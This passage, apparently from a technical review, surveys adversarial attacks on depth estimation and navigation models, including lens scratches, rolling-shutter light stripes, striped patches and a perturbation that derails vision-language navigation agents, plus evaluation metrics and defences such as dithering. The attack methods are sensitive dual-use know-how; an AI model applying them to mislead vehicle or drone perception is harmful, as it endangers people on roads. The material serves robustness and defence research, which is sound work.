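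The attacker can't adjust a scratch after making it, so the optimization averaged the loss over all frames in which the target vehicle appeared, using driving footage from the nuScenes data set. The table gives the resulting change in estimated distance at night, as a percentage of the true distance.

| Network | Random scratches | Optimized for closer | Optimized for farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | −7.8 | −29.1 | +8.5 |
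| md4all | −3.3 | −32.4 | +23.0 |
| DCPI-Depth | +6.2 | −8.8 | +35.9 |

The direction in which errors are easiest to cause differs between networks, so an attacker can't get a large error in any chosen direction. The scratches also lost some of their effect on new scenes and vehicles. He and colleagues emphasize their best result, which kept about 90% of its effect, but across their twelve combinations of network, time of day and direction, the scratches kept between 24% and 92%, with a median of about 63%.

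For the outdoor tests, the team mounted two synchronized cameras on a tripod, one behind a clean cover and the other behind a scratched one, and drove a white SUV towards them. The effect was strongest when the SUV was about 20 m away. In daylight, md4all placed it at roughly 26 m with the scratched cover and 20 m with the clean one. At night, the scratches made it seem closer. The reported shifts were about 4.7 m by day and 7.0 m at night, measured against the clean camera's estimate because the team had no laser measurements outdoors. When the SUV's lights were off, the scratched cover changed the average estimate by less than 2%.

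The attack worked even with a second camera. When the team scratched one side of a commercial stereo camera, its depth reading in the area of the streak was about 2 m, while the true distance was 21 m.

The scratch looks like ordinary wear to a person, and the streak looks like lens flare. Scratches are therefore harder to notice than printed textures, but the attacker needs unattended access to the particular vehicle. He and colleagues did not test the attack on a driving system or on cameras mounted behind a windscreen, as many car cameras are.

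### Light that only the camera records

An attacker can also use a lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice. Many camera sensors have a rolling shutter, which reads an image row by row instead of all at once, so some rows record the lamp on and others record it off. The image then has stripes that people at the scene can't see. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used this effect to mislead traffic-sign recognition, timing the lamp to the camera and the vehicle's movement so that the wrong answer lasted over many frames.

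They targeted recognition rather than distance. *Rolling in the Deep* (Guo and Tan, 2025) applies the same effect to the stereo cameras of drones, and its preliminary results suggest that the attack is feasible. Of the physical attacks on depth described here, this one comes closest to being imperceptible. The change to the recorded image need not be small, because a person looking at the scene does not see what the camera records.

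### Why stripes mislead stereo cameras

Repeating stripes can confuse a stereo system without any computed pattern. A point 20 m from KITTI's cameras has a disparity of 19.5 pixels. If it lies on a row of identical stripes that repeat every 10 pixels in the image, the area around it in the left image matches the right image equally well at disparities of 9.5, 19.5 and 29.5 pixels, which correspond to distances of 41 m, 20 m and 13 m. The stripes alone don't show which match is correct.

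*The Role of Cyclopean-Eye in Stereo Vision* (2025) explains that on a blank surface every match is equally poor, while a repeated pattern produces several good matches, only one of which is correct. A program that discards poor matches would therefore probably reject a blank wall and accept stripes. In the simple matcher described earlier, a wrong match within perfect stripes scores 0, the same as the correct match, so ordinary camera noise can determine which one the matcher picks.

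A network can also use other information, such as the ends of the row of stripes and the surfaces around it. It may also average the candidates. If it weights all three equally, the average is 19.5 pixels, which happens to be correct. If it averages only the two larger disparities, the result is 24.5 pixels, and the stripes appear to be 16 m away, a distance that none of the three candidates gives.

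The University of Florida news release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) describes tests of this weakness. A team led by Sara Rampazzi, working with two Japanese universities, found it in several sensors, matching algorithms and AI models. Black-and-white stripes can make an obstacle appear closer or farther away than it is. When the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, part of the vehicle appeared close enough in an autonomous car's perception system to trigger a response such as braking. According to Rampazzi, the problem can also occur without an attacker, for example with a striped fence.

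The team will present the study in November 2026 at ACM CCS, a computer-security conference, and the paper doesn't appear to be public yet. The release doesn't report distances, error rates, or whether the car braked in the test.

*DepthVanish* (2025) reports that plainly repeated textures misled stereo networks in digital tests but performed poorly as physical patches. One possible reason is that uneven light and print variation make the real copies slightly different, so the true match can still score best. Leaving regular gaps between the copies made the patches much more effective, possibly because blank areas have little detail to match. Liu and colleagues also arrived at patterns that combine repetition with gaps.

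The table shows how far each of these studies went beyond simulation. It also includes a Japanese study, *Evaluation of the effect of optical illusion images on drone collision avoidance* (Kawaoka, Ebine and Mori, 2024), which used trick-art pictures instead of repetition.

| Study | What a person would see | Test with real equipment | Vehicle or robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Florida | Stripes, or a checkerboard of light on a vehicle | Real sensors at a test site | Real vehicle |
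| *DepthVanish* | A striped patch | Intel RealSense depth camera | None |
| Liu and colleagues | A patch of repeated blocks with gaps | About 144 stereo pairs per test, from 10 m to 2 m away | Ground vehicle that carried the cameras |
| Kawaoka and colleagues | A trick-art picture | Commercial stereo camera | Drone in a simulator only |

Liu and colleagues had no laser scanner on their vehicle, so they computed the reference depth from the images. Kawaoka and colleagues found that the stereo errors created a risk of collision, but only for simulated drones.

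*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole vehicle with an optimized texture that makes it blend into the background in the depth map. The texture had little effect unless the optimization kept the two camera views consistent, as they would be for a real surface. The attack transferred less well to RAFT-Stereo, which refines its estimate in repeated steps. The study included tests on Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving platform.

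Research presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025 showed that symmetric backgrounds cause a related problem for models that estimate camera positions. If an object sits on a round mat made of six identical segments, a camera that moves 60 degrees around the mat sees the same background as before. A model that relies on the background could therefore estimate that the camera hasn't moved. As with the stripes, the images contain a correct set of matches and a false set that fits equally well.

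The two problems lead to different errors because the relative position of stereo cameras is known. A false match can therefore only move a point along its line of sight, so the error is confined to the striped surface. When the camera positions are unknown, a false set of matches can change the estimated positions and distort the whole scene. In both cases, a small irregularity can resolve the ambiguity, as the shadows of identical objects arranged in a circle did for VGGT.

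### Robots that act on what they see

A wrong depth map does harm only if a machine acts on it, and many of the tests above measure only the depth map. *AdvNav* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the behaviour of navigation agents under attack. These agents are programs that follow a written instruction through a building. At each step, the agent receives a first-person view and either moves to a neighbouring viewpoint or stops.

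The attack adds the same pattern to every view, within a fixed perturbation budget. The pattern is a smooth random texture that resembles fog or dust on the lens. The attacker changes only the images that reach the agent, so people in the building would see nothing unusual, though someone watching the camera feed might notice a haze, depending on the budget.

The attacker in this study can't see the model's weights or gradients, but can submit altered views and see the probability the agent assigns to each possible move, as well as the final navigation scores. This is generous access for what the paper calls a black-box setting. A commercial robot might not reveal these probabilities, and computing the scores requires knowing the goal and the correct route.

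The search uses two scores and a signal for whether the agent left the reference route. The first score combines how far from the goal the agent stops with how efficient its path was. On short routes, this score barely changes until the agent suddenly fails, so it often gives the search little guidance. The second score adds up, over all steps, the probability of the most likely wrong move minus that of the correct one. If an agent gives the correct move a probability of 60% and the most likely wrong move 30%, that step contributes −0.3. If a pattern changes these to 45% and 44%, the step contributes −0.01. The agent still goes the right way, but the higher score indicates that the pattern is working.

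An attack counted as successful if the agent completed an instruction with clean views but failed with altered ones. The success rate was 49.7% against HAMT, a network trained for navigation. Against MapGPT, which lets a general-purpose model choose the moves, it was 66.0% with Qwen3-VL and 87.3% with GPT-4V, a model from 2023. These rates do not measure how far the agents strayed.

All the tests took place in simulated indoor scenes, where agents jump between fixed viewpoints, with no physical robot. The results also can't be attributed to depth errors, because a fog-like pattern could hide a doorway or a landmark as easily as it could change an apparent distance.

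Most attacks on models that control robots use visible patches or altered objects rather than imperceptible perturbations. Li, Jiang and colleagues describe four earlier attacks on an agent's vision, of which three alter the scene and one changes the camera images directly. A patch has a practical advantage because it stays in place while the robot moves and doesn't require access to the robot's software.

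Drones have faced several visible attacks. In 2022, Zhou, Yan and colleagues' DoubleStar attack projected light at stereo cameras to create false obstacles. heise online's *FlyTrap disables autonomous targeting drones with an umbrella* describes how researchers at the University of California, Irvine, used a specially patterned umbrella against drones that track a target by camera. The pattern draws the drone down towards the umbrella, where someone can capture it or make it crash. The attack targets the drone's tracking system rather than a depth network, but it still causes a distance error, because the drone comes closer than it should.

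## How robustness is measured and what defences achieve

The umbrella and the striped patches are visible attacks, but a reported success with a faint perturbation means little until researchers have shown that people miss the change and that the depth error matters. Researchers also need to test a reported defence against a strong enough attack. Studies measure these things differently, and some of the differences are large enough to reverse a conclusion.

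### Whether people notice the change

The perturbation budget is easy to enforce, but it ignores where the changes fall. If an attacker brightens a square covering 1% of a picture by eight levels, a person may well see its edges in a clear sky but probably wouldn't notice it in a hedge. The budget is 8/255 in both cases, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio is about 50 decibels, which would normally suggest a nearly identical image. Brightening the entire picture by eight levels gives only 30 decibels, although it would look like a slightly longer exposure.

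LPIPS, the perceptual distance used in the splatting experiments, responds to structure and texture that a pixel average ignores. It passes both images through a pretrained image network and compares the internal features at several layers, using weights fitted to people's judgements about which of two distorted patches looks closer to the original. But LPIPS is differentiable, so an attacker can include it in the loss and search for changes that people notice but LPIPS scores as small. A low LPIPS is therefore weaker evidence that a perturbation is imperceptible when the attack has optimized for it.

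Testing people avoids that problem, but the result depends on what they are asked. Wong and colleagues drew their 20 perturbed images at random from the 10% rescalings and the two flips, and their viewers spotted one on average. They don't report how often viewers called two identical images different. If that also happened about once in 20 pairs, the viewers were guessing, but if it never happened, a few perturbations were visible. Viewers who are unsure can also answer "same", so forcing them to pick the perturbed image from a pair is a more sensitive test.

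In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether adversarial perturbations affect people. According to Google DeepMind (2024), participants saw a pair of perturbed images and had to pick, for example, the more cat-like one, although neither looked like a cat. If the perturbations had no effect, people would choose each image half the time. They chose the image perturbed towards "cat" more than half the time, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two levels out of 255. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a co-author reports that the effect grew with the perturbation budget. The team computed the perturbations on several vision models at once and attributes the effect to statistical regularities in natural images that influence both people and networks.

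Two levels is less than half of the largest budget in the 2020 depth attacks, so a perturbation that viewers fail to spot may still influence them slightly. This does not make people as vulnerable as the networks, because the bias appears only over many choices, whereas the strongest attacks changed a car's estimated distance from 20 m to almost 80 m. The experiment also asked people about what a picture contains, not about depth. A depth version would perturb an image so that a network places one of two objects nearer, then ask people which is nearer. Depth researchers do not seem to have run this experiment.

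### Whether the depth is wrong

Let d be the predicted depth of a pixel, d* its true depth and n the number of pixels. Most studies report some of these measures:

- absolute relative error = (1/n) Σ |d − d*| / d*
- root-mean-square error = √( (1/n) Σ (d − d*)² )
- share within a factor of 1.25 = the share of pixels where the larger of d/d* and d*/d is below 1.25

Absolute relative error treats a 10% error the same way at any distance. Root mean squared error is in metres and is dominated by distant surfaces, because a 10% error at 50 m adds 100 times as much to the sum of squares as a 10% error at 5 m. The third metric is the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, and it can change abruptly at that threshold. If the original predictions are perfect, an attack that makes everything appear 19% nearer leaves the share at 100%, while a 20% shift cuts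 it to zero.

Many studies also rescale each prediction to fit the true depth before scoring it. Models that output relative depth need this step, since their overall scale is arbitrary. The usual fit multiplies every predicted depth by the factor a that minimizes the squared error:

a = Σ d · d* / Σ d²

If an attack shrinks all depths by 10%, the fit sets a to 1/0.9 and undoes the attack exactly. The table shows this for a scene of four points at 5, 10, 20 and 50 m.

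| Predicted depths (m) | Absolute relative error | Root-mean-square error (m) | Within a factor of 1.25 | Absolute relative error, rescaled | Root-mean-square error, rescaled (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5, 9, 18, 45 (all 10% nearer) | 0.10 | 2.75 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 5.5, 9, 22, 45 (10% errors in both directions) | 0.10 | 2.75 | 100% | 0.11 | 2.05 |
| 5, 10, 30, 50 (one object 50% farther) | 0.125 | 5.00 | 75% | 0.16 | 4.31 |

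Without rescaling, the first two attacks get identical scores on every measure. With rescaling, the first appears to have no effect, although it would make a vehicle brake at the wrong moment. In the last row, the fit shrinks the whole scene to compensate for one misplaced object, which spreads some of the error to points that the network had estimated correctly.

The score also depends on which pixels are used to fit the scale. The Procedural Depth Evaluation (PDE) benchmark, presented in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, usually scores a single object, such as a chair, and fits the scale, and for some models a constant offset, on that object's pixels alone. If an attack made the whole chair appear 50% farther away, the score would not change. This is sensible for measuring whether a model gets an object's shape right, but it would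 miss the most dangerous attacks on driving networks. Studies of models that output metres should therefore report errors both with and without rescaling.

A study can also compare the attacked prediction with the clean one rather than with the ground truth, as PDE does for changes that don't alter the scene's geometry. If a model misplaces the left half of a desk in one picture and the right half in another by the same amount, its accuracy looks stable even though its predictions disagree. PDE reports the variation in error and the disagreement between predictions separately.

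### Whether the attacker tried hard enough

A small error under attack can mean that the network is robust or that the attack failed to find a damaging perturbation. PGD needs enough steps for the loss to level off, and the steps must be large enough to cross the perturbation budget together. Because PGD can get stuck, a careful evaluator also restarts it from several random patterns and keeps the highest error for each image. Comparing this error with the error from random noise of the same size shows how much of the damage comes from the direction of the perturbation.

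These precautions are not enough against a defence that hides the gradient. Suppose a program rounds each pixel value to 0, 0.5 or 1 before the network runs. A value of 0.255 becomes 0.5, and so do nearby values, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But lowering the value by 0.006, about one and a half levels, takes it below the 0.25 threshold and it becomes 0, which changes the network's input by half the full range. Researchers call hiding the gradient in this way gradient masking. The errors still exist, but PGD can't find them.

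An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. If the defence rounds pixel values, the attacker can use a straight-through estimator, which applies the rounding when computing the output but ignores it when computing the gradient. If the defence averages over several copies of the image, the attacker averages the gradient over the same copies. Some results suggest that the defence is still masking gradients, such as an error that stops growing as the perturbation budget rises, or a one-step attack that beats a many-step one. Another warning sign is an adaptive attack that does less damage than an ordinary one, because an attacker who knows the defence could always use the ordinary attack instead.

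An experiment in *Dithering Defense* (University of Geneva, May 2026) shows that testing a defence only against attacks not adapted to it can be misleading. The team attacked an indoor depth network with PGD, then mirrored the perturbed image left to right before running the network, which reduced the root-mean-square error from 6.41 to 2.12 m. By this test alone, mirroring would look like a strong defence, but it offers no real protection because an attacker who expects it can compute the perturbation for the mirrored image.

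### Robustness without an attacker

Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, distinguish adversarial attacks from noisy or distorted inputs and from shifts between training and test data. This matters for depth estimation because the best-developed benchmarks cover only the last two.

PDE renders 38 scenes, each with an object of interest, and changes one aspect at a time, producing 13,693 variations across 12 kinds of change. It tests nine models, including Depth Anything V2, Depth Pro and UniDepthV2. Lighting had little effect, even with strong shadows. The models had much more trouble when the camera rolled, or when it zoomed while moving so that the object stayed the same size in the image. The variance of the error was about three times as large for the zoom as for lighting. Depth Pro was the most accurate model, but UniDepthV2 and Metric3D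 V2 were more stable. Thin bars in front of a chair made Depth Anything V2 estimate a nearly vertical seat, though it got the shape right with fewer bars.

KITTI-C, part of the 2023 RoboDepth benchmark, adds synthetic corruptions to driving photographs. *OpenDepth* (Zhang, Li and Yang, 2026) gives errors for current models on clean KITTI images and on four of these corruptions. The table shows the absolute relative error in per cent, after rescaling each image. The OpenDepth model is the team's own, and Depth Anything-AC is a version of Depth Anything adapted to bad conditions.

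| Model | Clean | Dark | Snow | Motion blur | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Pro | 6.8 | 14.5 | 19.7 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 8.3 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| Depth Anything-AC | 8.3 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 12.6 | 15.3 |
| OpenDepth | 6.3 | 12.6 | 11.7 | 11.8 | 14.1 |

Depth Pro is more accurate than Depth Anything V2 on clean images but less accurate under every corruption, so clean accuracy is again a poor predictor of stability. OpenDepth's lead under corruption is small, and its training included darkened, snowy and blurred images, so the test is closer to its training data than to Depth Pro's.

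None of these numbers measures the effect of an attack. The corruptions raise errors to between 1.4 and 2.9 times their clean values, but they were not chosen to exploit a particular network. Insufficient robustness may also leave models vulnerable to adversarial attacks, as the PDE paper states, but PDE contains no computed attack patterns, and a model that is stable under new lighting could still fail against one. Results from Lao and colleagues weakly suggest that resisting attacks and resisting corruptions are different problems. Their defence removed up to 29% of the error that attacks caused in optical flow, the estimated motion between video frames, but recovered only 7.5% of the accuracy lost to snow and 3.7% of that lost to rain.

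For image classifiers, RobustBench ranks models under a shared set of strong attacks. Single-image depth estimation appears to have no equivalent in common use as of October 2026. DispBench comes closest, but it covers stereo networks. Researchers who propose a defence for depth therefore choose their own attack, budget and error measure, and different choices can produce very different robustness results for the same backbone.

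### Dithering the input

Dithering is an old printing technique that imitates many shades with a few. Floyd and Steinberg's version, from 1976, works through the image pixel by pixel, rounds each value to the nearest allowed level, and passes the rounding error to neighbours it has not yet reached. Suppose the allowed levels are 0, 0.5 and 1, and two neighbouring values are both 0.30. The first becomes 0.5, which is 0.20 too bright. The program subtracts 7/16 of that excess from the next value, which drops to 0.21 and becomes 0. The rest is subtracted from pixels in the row below. Over a larger area, the average stays close to 0.30.

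If an attacker adds 0.01 to the first value, the two outputs are still 0.5 and 0, but the change alters the error that the program passes on and may flip a pixel further along. Dithering therefore scrambles fine patterns but should preserve a faint brightening of a broad region, because the brightening increases the share of bright dots. An attacker who knows this could look for smoother perturbations.

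The Geneva team dithered images before passing them to the smallest DINOv2 backbone, whose features fed a depth head, and left the weights unchanged. They tested on indoor images from NYUv2, using attacks with a perturbation budget of 3/255 and 50 steps. Besides PGD, they used PGD with momentum and the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), which averages the gradient over randomly resized, flipped and rotated blocks so that the perturbation survives processing. The table gives the root-mean-square error in metres. The blur is a Gaussian filter over 9 × 9 pixels.

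| Processing | Clean | PGD | PGD with momentum | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 6.41 | 6.28 | 4.11 |
| JPEG compression | 0.57 | 1.41 | 2.21 | 3.62 |
| Blur | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Strong diffusion denoising | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Dithering, 3 levels, then blur | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Dithering, 20 levels | 0.52 | 2.56 | 4.37 | 3.90 |

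Without a defence, three levels of change raised the error almost twelvefold. SIA was the weakest attack on the undefended network but the strongest against most defences, so the strongest attack on an undefended model may be a poor test of a defended one. Rounding to 20 levels is too fine to remove much of the perturbation.

Dithering to three levels raised the clean error by 7%. Adding blur raised it by 24% but lowered the error under SIA from 0.87 to 0.80 m. The team recommends the combination, but for depth most of the benefit comes from the blur. Blur alone kept the error at 0.74 m under PGD. Dithering before the blur reduced this by only 0.03 m, though it reduced the error under SIA by 0.12 m.

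The Geneva team's work stands apart because it tested an adaptive attack on depth. In some steps, the attack rounded the image to between 3 and 15 levels and used a straight-through estimator for the gradient. In the worst case, three-level dithering without blur, the adaptive attack raised the error under SIA from 0.87 to 0.96 m. With blur, the error went from 0.80 to 0.79 m, so the adaptive attack was no stronger than the ordinary one.

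The team takes this as a sign of resilience, but it is also the warning sign described above. As described in the paper, the adaptive attack accounts for rounding but not for the blur, which is smooth enough for PGD to handle directly. Rounding the image at every step made the attack so weak that the undefended backbone classified 92% of images correctly, compared with 0.4% under ordinary SIA. An attacker who computed gradients through the exact defence, including both dithering and blur, might do considerably better. The figures therefore show that the defence stops attacks that don't account for it, but not how well it would work against an attack designed for it.

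The paper reports depth errors for only one attack budget and only the smallest of three backbone sizes. The team tested the larger backbones on image retrieval, where dithering worked better as the backbone grew and blur became harmful for the largest. If the same holds for depth estimation, a larger backbone could do without the blur and avoid the loss of clean accuracy it causes.

The team also tried dithering on PaliGemma, a vision-language model, after attacking its image encoder. On open-ended questions about photographs, SIA reduced accuracy from 77% to 33%. Three-level dithering kept accuracy under attack at 62%, but lowered accuracy on clean images to 69%. The team did not score depth questions separately. A model that relies on fine texture to judge distance might lose more accuracy from dithering than one that only names objects.

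### Averaging over shifted copies

Lao and colleagues shift the image by up to d pixels in each direction without changing its colours, run the encoder on every shifted copy, shift the resulting feature maps back into place, and average them. With d = 1 there are 9 copies, and with d = 3 there are 49. The features of the real scene should line up after the shift back. The perturbation was computed for one position on the pixel grid, so its effects should differ between copies and partly cancel.

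If those effects were unrelated, averaging 49 copies would shrink them to a seventh of their size. The measured effects were related, however. In an image classifier, the average correlation between copies ranged from 0.09 at the first layer to 0.41 deeper in, under an attack that took the averaging into account. For N copies whose effects are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, the remaining share is about

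√( (1 + (N − 1) ρ) / N )

With 49 copies and the 0.36 measured at the last layer, this gives 0.61. Averaging would remove about two-fifths of the effect rather than six-sevenths, and more copies would hardly help. This rough calculation fits the modest results on depth.

The team tested single-image depth estimation on 648 NYUv2 images, using two larger DINOv2 backbones and ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. The squared relative error in the table divides each squared error by the true depth, so it gives large errors more weight than the absolute relative error does.

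| Backbone | Measure | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, with defence | Share of damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Root-mean-square error (m) | 0.396 | 0.645 | 0.564 | 33% |
| ViT-B | Absolute relative error | 0.100 | 0.168 | 0.155 | 19% |
| ViT-B | Squared relative error | 0.061 | 0.383 | 0.163 | 68% |
| ViT-L | Root-mean-square error (m) | 0.373 | 0.588 | 0.573 | 7% |
| ViT-L | Absolute relative error | 0.093 | 0.163 | 0.159 | 6% |
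| ViT-L | Squared relative error | 0.054 | 0.236 | 0.150 | 47% |

The 68% that the paper highlights is the best of these six results. The defence evidently removes some of the largest errors but leaves most of the ordinary ones. On the larger backbone, it reversed only 6% of the increase in absolute relative error caused by the attack.

This attack raised the root-mean-square error by 0.25 m or less, although its budget was more than twice that of the Geneva team, whose PGD attack raised the error by almost 6 m on the same data set. The backbones in this attack were larger, but size probably doesn't explain the gap, because the Geneva team found all three DINOv2 sizes equally vulnerable in image retrieval. The gap may be partly due to this attack using ten steps rather than 50, and the depth heads or the loss may also have differed. The two sets of results can't be compared until someone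 runs the same attack on both defences.

Lao and colleagues ran no adaptive attack on depth, but they did run one on classifiers of small photographs. Under 100-step PGD, accuracy was 46% without the defence and 55% with it, falling to 52% when the attack accounted for every shifted copy. The gain is real, but these classifiers had already gone through adversarial training. The team argues that adaptive attacks are impractical because they need 10.6 GB of memory for one ordinary-sized image, but many consumer graphics cards have more than that, and an attacker can save memory by processing the copies one at a time.

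The depth results also don't include the error on clean images with the defence. In image classification, the defence raised clean accuracy slightly, from 74.9% to 75.2%, so any increase in depth error on clean images may be small. The extra computation is moderate, at about 0.06 seconds per image with 49 copies for a standard classifier on an old graphics card.

The same defence gave larger improvements on stereo matching. Lao's team attacked PSMNet on KITTI and also tried randomized smoothing, an older method that averages a model's predictions over copies of the input with added random noise. The table gives the average disparity error in pixels under a many-step attack.

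| Budget | No defence | Shifted copies (d = 2) | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 0.005 | 64.0 | 18.0 | 11.1 |
| 0.01 | 131.7 | 44.8 | 62.6 |
| 0.02 | 161.7 | 77.6 | 149.0 |

The team highlights the 72% reduction in average error that shifted copies achieved at a budget of 0.005, but randomized smoothing achieved 83% at that budget. Shifted copies did better at the two larger budgets. Neither defence made the network usable. At 0.005, 85% of pixels in the disparity map were wrong without a defence, and about 70% were still wrong with either method.

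### Training on perturbed images

The previous two defences leave the network as it is, which suits a shared backbone that many systems already use. Adversarial training changes the weights. Wong and colleagues computed perturbations that rescaled the scene by 5% or 10% for 22,600 KITTI stereo pairs. They then trained Monodepth2 to give the same depth for the perturbed image as for the original, which requires no measured depth. The loss was

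|f(x + δ) − f(x)| / f(x)

The table gives the percentage difference between the attacked prediction and a target 10% nearer or farther. An attack with no effect would score about 10, and a perfect attack would score 0.

| Budget | No defence | Gaussian blur | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | about 3 | similar to training | about 7 |
| 0.02 | about 0.5 | about 3 | about 5 |

After training, the attacks achieved roughly a third of the requested shift at the smallest perturbation budget and half at the largest. Half of a 10% shift still changes the estimated distance of a car 20 m away by a metre. Training was clearly better than blur at larger budgets, perhaps because blur destroys only weak perturbations.

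The perturbations used in training were probably easier to resist than they should have been. Training took about four hours, while computing a fresh perturbation for each of the 22,600 images would take about 75 hours at 12 seconds each. The team must therefore have prepared the perturbations in advance, whereas standard adversarial training recomputes them as the weights change. The paper doesn't make clear whether the final test used new perturbations computed for the trained network. This can matter a great deal, since new perturbations often damaged the retrained stereo networks several times as much as the old ones did.

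Wong and colleagues do not report the trained network's accuracy on clean images, so the defence's effect on it is unknown. There is also a risk that the network reduces the loss by becoming less sensitive to the image in general. They trained and tested only on rescaling. An attack that removes a pedestrian changes few depths, and a network trained to resist global shifts might not resist it. A 2024 study was mainly about adversarial training for depth estimation, but it focused on attacks in the physical world.

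## Whether depth is easier to attack than recognition

Yamanaka and colleagues expected depth networks to be inherently vulnerable because a single image does not determine depth, and several other arguments support the same conclusion. A fair test has to change only the task and keep the network, perturbation budget and attack fixed. Researchers can come close to this by freezing one backbone and training a small output layer, called a head, for each task.

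### One backbone, several tasks

*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on DINOv2 and its predecessor DINO across three tasks. It trained a separate linear layer, or head, to name the object in a small photograph, assign a category to every pixel (segmentation), and estimate the distance of every pixel in NYUv2's images of rooms. All attacks used PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. The embedding attack ignored the heads and pushed the backbone's features as far as possible from their clean values, while the direct attack maximized the error of one head.

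The segmentation score in the table is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area covered by at least one of them, averaged over categories. It runs from 0 to 1. "Small" and "base" are two sizes of DINOv2.

| Task | Backbone | Clean | Embedding attack | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | small | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| | base | 98% | 4% | 0% |
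| Segmentation, ADE20K (overlap) | small | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | base | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Depth, NYUv2 (root-mean-square error) | small | 0.49 m | 1.54 m | 2.60 m |
| | base | 0.46 m | 1.29 m | 2.74 m |

All three tasks failed, so the table does not support the idea that recognition is safe at this budget. Two 2025 studies attacked such backbones without using any head.

In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) altered images so that their DINOv2 features pointed away from those of the clean images. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255, limited the typical change to about 2.5 levels, and saved the images as ordinary files before testing them. On the small backbone, classification accuracy fell from 96.3% to 0.1% and the segmentation score from 81.4 to 11.6 out of 100. An attack aimed at the classification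 head cut the segmentation score to 19.8, but one aimed at the segmentation head left classification accuracy at 40.6%. The paper mentions depth estimation as a use of these backbones but does not test it.

The other study, *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025), did measure depth. Its attack targets the attention weights in the last layer. It multiplies each clean weight by the matching weight under attack and minimizes the sum of the products. For example, if a patch gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three other patches, the clean sum is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. If a perturbation reverses the weights to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the sum drops to 0.18, and the patch now draws most of its information from the patch that used to have the lowest weight.

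At a budget of 8/255, this attack raised the depth error of the small DINOv2 from 0.49 to 1.50 m and that of the base version from 0.46 to 1.35 m. Segmentation overlap fell to 0.008 and 0.010. Silva and colleagues tested classification on other networks. At the same budget, accuracy on CLIP fell to about 1%. On ordinary vision transformers, the attack changed 84 to 86% of the labels at only 2/255. Their depth results are close to those of the 2024 embedding attack, which needed 20 steps instead of 250. They also list 2.60 and 2.74 m for the direct attack and cite Kowalczuk and colleagues, so these are probably the same measurements and not a second test.

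Pulfer and colleagues define a score for how much of the damage an attacker can do without knowing the task:

η = 100 × (score without a head − clean score) / (score with the direct attack − clean score)

In the table above, the embedding attack does at least 96% of the direct attack's damage on classification and essentially all of it on segmentation. On depth, it does 50% for the small backbone and 36% for the base one. On these numbers, an attacker who knows only which public backbone a system uses would do relatively less harm to depth than to recognition. Part of that gap comes from the measures, though, since accuracy cannot fall below zero and the depth error could still grow considerably.

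Knowing the backbone may also not be enough for an attack to succeed. Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on the public DINOv2 and tested them on classifiers built from it. Accuracy under attack was 10% when training had adjusted only small added components and 92% when it had adjusted all the weights. They did not run this test on a depth network.

Defences show no clear difference between the tasks either. Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned the older DINO backbone to keep its features stable under perturbation. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the embedding attack from 1% to 73% and reduced the depth error from 1.28 to 0.92 m. Under the direct attacks, accuracy was still 2% and the depth error fell only from 1.79 to 1.71 m. The failure is less surprising because the tests used twice the fine-tuning budget of 4/255.

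### Why the scores cannot be ranked

Whether a fivefold rise in depth error is worse than a fall in recognition accuracy from 94% to zero depends on the depth metric. If an attack makes perfect depth predictions 15% too large, every pixel stays within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, but the absolute relative error rises from 0 to 0.15, which is more than Monodepth's error on clean KITTI images.

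Attacks on depth and recognition could be compared by how far they push a model's score toward that of a blind guess, the best score available without looking at the image. The universal pattern that fooled Monodepth in 2018 moved its error 108% of the way. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common categories and a blind accuracy of 10%, a drop in accuracy from 94% to zero is 112% of the way. By this standard the two failures are about equal. But the classifier's accuracy can't fall below zero, while a depth error can keep growing until the depth head reaches its largest possible output.

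The depth errors also vary too much between studies to rank the two tasks. On NYUv2, Lao and colleagues' attack on a DINOv2 backbone produced an error of 0.65 m, Kowalczuk and colleagues' attack 2.74 m, and the dithering team's attack 6.41 m. With a tenfold spread within one task, a modest difference between tasks would be very hard to detect.

The choice of loss may account for some of this. Kowalczuk and colleagues attacked depth through the loss used to train the head. Its main part, in the standard form, is

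L = √( (1/T) Σ gᵢ² − (0.85/T²) (Σ gᵢ)² )

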